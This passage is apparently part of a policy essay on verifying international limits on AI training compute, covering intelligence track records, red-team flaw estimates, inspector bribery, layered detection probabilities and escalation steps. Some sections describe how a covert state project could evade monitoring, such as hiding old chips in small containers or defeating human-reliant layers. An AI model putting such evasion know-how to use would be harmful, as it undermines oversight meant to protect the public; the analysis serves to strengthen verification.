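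Nobody knows what share of hidden programs these methods uncover, because nobody can count the programs that were never found. The closest figure comes from Alex Bollfrass, who compared Cold War intelligence estimates of nuclear programs and summarised the results in Good Authority. American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong in half of theirs. But an agency can score well on this measure by correctly reporting every year that a country has no weapons program. Underestimates have also been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, so an agency's failure to find a program is less reassuring than the 90 percent accuracy rate would make it seem.

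Past cases also show that secret programs can escape detection. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* reports that the CIA missed Israel's nuclear program at Dimona and that other agencies did worse. Hansen's *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* (2011) lists Iraq in 1991 and Libya until 2004 among programs that surprised observers. Even a huge workforce does not guarantee public exposure. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, yet the public learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence knew much earlier because it had recruited people inside the project.

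Bollfrass found that estimates were better for countries under stricter IAEA inspections, because even inspectors who only check declared sites make secret work harder to hide. Estimates were worse for programs that relied heavily on imports, which suggests that chips bought through foreign sellers may also be hard to trace. Diplomatic promises also improved estimates, because the restrictions a government refused to accept suggested which options it wanted to keep.

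AI may change how well intelligence gathering works. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will flood analysts with false information and may weaken the security of electronic communications, making human sources more important. But it also suggests that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate, which would make those sources harder to reach.

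### Unknown ways to cheat

Testers can show that a known attack fails, but they cannot test an attack that only the prover has thought of and rehearsed on its own copy of the equipment.

Comparing the flaws that different red teams find gives a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The formula for estimating uncounted chips from two lists gives a total of 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 flaws. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. As with hidden chips, the estimate is too low if some flaws are so hard to find that both teams miss them. Confidence should rise if a new, well-funded team finds nothing, but it should fall considerably if even one serious flaw is found late in testing.

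The verifier can make rehearsal less useful by keeping some of its methods secret. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details, so that outsiders can examine them, and withholding others. A prover that has beaten its own copy of the equipment still wouldn't know what other methods it faces. Requiring the prover to store the data behind its commitments for ten years could also help, because it would then have to worry about tests that nobody has invented yet.

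### Better algorithms

Every limit on chips or computation assumes that a violation will continue to need about as much computing as it does today. No experiment can confirm this, because it depends on future discoveries, some of which a covert project might make and keep secret.

Suppose a violation takes 10,000 H100s today and the requirement falls threefold each year. After two years it would take about 1,100 chips, and after four years about 120. Koopmanschap and Barten show that this would make a satellite search harder. A site with 10,000 chips needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. At 1,000 chips, the coolers resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. One hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container that looks ordinary from the outside. There would also be more data centers to check. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 draw over 10 MW, and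 10,000 to 30,000 draw over 0.1 MW.

Governments could track how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of ability by having developers retrain a model of that ability every year with the best methods available. They would have time to adjust to a steady decline, but not to a sudden breakthrough. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the four with specific limits would ban training above levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range that reflects disagreement about where the danger begins or how much of it to accept.

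*AI 2040: Plan A* tries to limit the damage by restricting algorithmic progress while letting monitored computing power grow. A reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* explains that this is because algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects. Tom Davidson objects that the approach builds up "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that developers could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed.

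Both Astral Codex Ten and Baker and colleagues expect verification to work only for a limited time. Baker and colleagues see its role as overseeing the most advanced AI long enough for societies to prepare defenses before the same abilities become cheap. Astral Codex Ten argues that an agreement without trust becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, so the agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

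### Loyal inspectors and staff

Verification depends on inspectors and technicians being honest, because an inspector who takes a bribe can approve a broken seal and a technician can install an altered tap. Testers could offer staged bribes and count how many people report them, but the results would not show how an inspector will respond years later to a larger offer, blackmail or an appeal to patriotism.

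An agreement can reduce how much depends on one person. If 5 percent of inspectors are corrupt and one signature is enough, 5 percent of approvals are unreliable. Requiring signatures from two inspectors, chosen independently and at random, lowers this to 0.25 percent. The benefit disappears if both come from an agency whose leaders have decided to ignore violations, so the inspectors should come from different governments and send their findings directly to both governments.

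The choice of verifier involves a similar compromise. Baker and colleagues expect a prover to trust an international body more than a rival's inspectors, but such a body would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence service. They suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews.

### The purpose of a workload

A rerun can confirm that a model produced a certain output, but even a complete and honest record does not show what the user intended to do with that output. For example, the same AI-written code could be used by a company looking for flaws in its own software or by an army preparing an attack.

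The War on the Rocks article compares this with biological weapons, where a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or disease agents. Missile silos are easier to verify because they are large, stay in one place and have few other uses. AI clusters are large and visible like silos, but, like a fermenter, one cluster may serve several purposes, including commercial, scientific and military work.

Other evidence can make a stated purpose more or less believable. Engineers can say in interviews whether the declared purpose matches what their managers told them. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing declarations with an organisation's incentives. For example, an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations would deserve a closer look.

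The safest approach is to write rules about what the verifier can measure, such as the size of a training run or whether a program is on an approved list. Such rules may not achieve what governments want, since a model trained with little compute can still be harmful. Baker and colleagues consider how to turn policy goals into technical rules a separate, unsolved problem, and recommend cautious limits that governments review regularly.

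### Whether governments act on the evidence

Detection deters a prover only if the prover expects a response. Sanctions, export controls and military action also hurt the government that uses them, so it may prefer to accept an innocent explanation. The IAEA reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so reporting to the Council would be of little use in a dispute between them.

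Past agreements suggest how political support can fail. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Better sensors would probably not have kept either agreement in force.

Critics of Plan A accept that it would make cheating visible and damaging to the cheater, but point out that someone still has to decide whether an unexplained reading is an accounting error or part of a covert project. The plan's own list of possible failures includes regulators deferring to the companies they oversee and leaders underestimating risks because they want to succeed. Incentives can make deliberate cheating unprofitable, but they don't stop an official from explaining away an awkward result. The critics would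 hold these officials to an explicit standard of conduct, including telling the truth even when doing so harms them. This may help, but it is as hard to test whether officials would keep to the standard under pressure as it is to test their loyalty.

Procedures agreed in advance leave less room for wishful thinking. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence:

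1. Ask the prover for an explanation.
2. Investigate the suspicious site more closely, with extra samples and interviews.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows.
4. Demand that some or all of the prover's declared clusters shut down during the investigation.
5. Impose part of the penalty.

The last step is meant to deter a prover from combining many ambiguous violations into a large one. Governments could rehearse these steps with invented evidence to see where decisions stall. But a rehearsal would leave out the main difficulty, which is that a real accusation could end the agreement or start a crisis.

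### Do many layers make up for weak ones?

The usual reply to these doubts is that a scheme can combine many kinds of evidence. If three layers each miss 30 percent of violations for unrelated reasons, they jointly miss only 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that a single cause defeats all three, the joint miss rate is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 ≈ 12 percent.

| Layers, each missing 30% | No shared cause of failure | 5% chance of a shared cause | 10% chance of a shared cause |
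|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 2.7% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Six | 0.07% | 5.1% | 10.1% |

With a 10 percent chance of a shared cause of failure, doubling the number of layers lowers the miss rate only from 12.4 to 10.1 percent. Halving that chance instead lowers the miss rate to 7.6 percent, so removing common weaknesses can reduce misses more than adding layers.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent". This is most accurate when the layers use different technology and suppliers. The three layers that rely on people are less independent, since a small, isolated and loyal team could defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and human spies together. This matters particularly for a hidden site full of old chips, because taps and meters at declared sites would not detect it, and Baker and colleagues concede that chips made before an agreement would be difficult to trace.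 The verifier might then depend mostly on the three layers that rely on people, which have the clearest shared weakness.

Technical and human layers can also strengthen each other, making the combination stronger than the simple calculation suggests. To defeat a chip's security features, a prover needs experts to find a flaw, technicians to exploit it and managers to approve the work, and any of them could reveal it. One hardware security academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 researchers in the field, so a verifier might be able to give most of the leading ones a private chance to report such work.

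Trials with planted violations can measure how often verification layers fail together against known evasion methods. For unknown methods, the chance of a shared failure is a matter of judgment, and the 10 percent used here is only an example. A verifier should therefore be suspicious of a very low combined miss rate if the calculation does not include a shared cause of failure.

Harack and colleagues also recommend combining tools so that each covers the others' weaknesses, but they put more weight on designing for bad conditions. Two of their four pessimistic assumptions, fast algorithmic progress and efficient training across many sites, address doubts that combining tools alone cannot remove. A scheme built for those conditions has to cover small data centers as well as large ones. Their assumptions do not include corrupt inspectors or governments that ignore evidence, so a scheme designed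 for all four could still fail for those reasons.

### How much doubt to accept

Governments cannot remove the remaining doubt by demanding ever more monitoring. The War on the Rocks article argues that each additional measure may expose valuable secrets. A series of simple reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. Better AI increases this risk, because the tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract more from innocent data. A rival's future systems might also extract more from data collected today, so storing data for a long time helps to deter cheating but increases the risk to honest provers.

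The article proposes separating evidence of compliance from all other information, and letting the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. It describes this approach as unproven against a hostile state. The sealed rooms and fingerprints described earlier are meant to do this, but they protect the contents of workloads better than they hide the size of a country's AI program and its pattern of activity.

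Engineers can estimate how large a violation might escape detection, but governments have to decide whether that risk is acceptable. A government that expects a small lead in AI to bring lasting dominance may find even a hidden site of 10,000 chips intolerable. One that mainly wants to avoid surprises may accept it, especially if its own programs stay private in return. Governments may also agree to leave out of a treaty what they cannot verify. In 1963, after failing to agree on the number of inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones.

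China's objections to tracking features in American chips show how differently two governments can see the same measure. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to gain access or control).

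The US government could treat a chip's location report as evidence that nobody has smuggled the chip, but the Chinese government could worry that the same function reveals where China keeps its computing power and comes with a hidden way to switch the chip off. Nvidia cannot fully disprove that a hidden off switch exists, for the same reason that no verifier can prove a complex chip free of hidden flaws. Baker and colleagues recommend that any feature able to disable chips require approval from several parties. China might also find equipment outside the chip easier to accept, particularly if Chinese engineers could inspect it and the same equipment were required for American chips.
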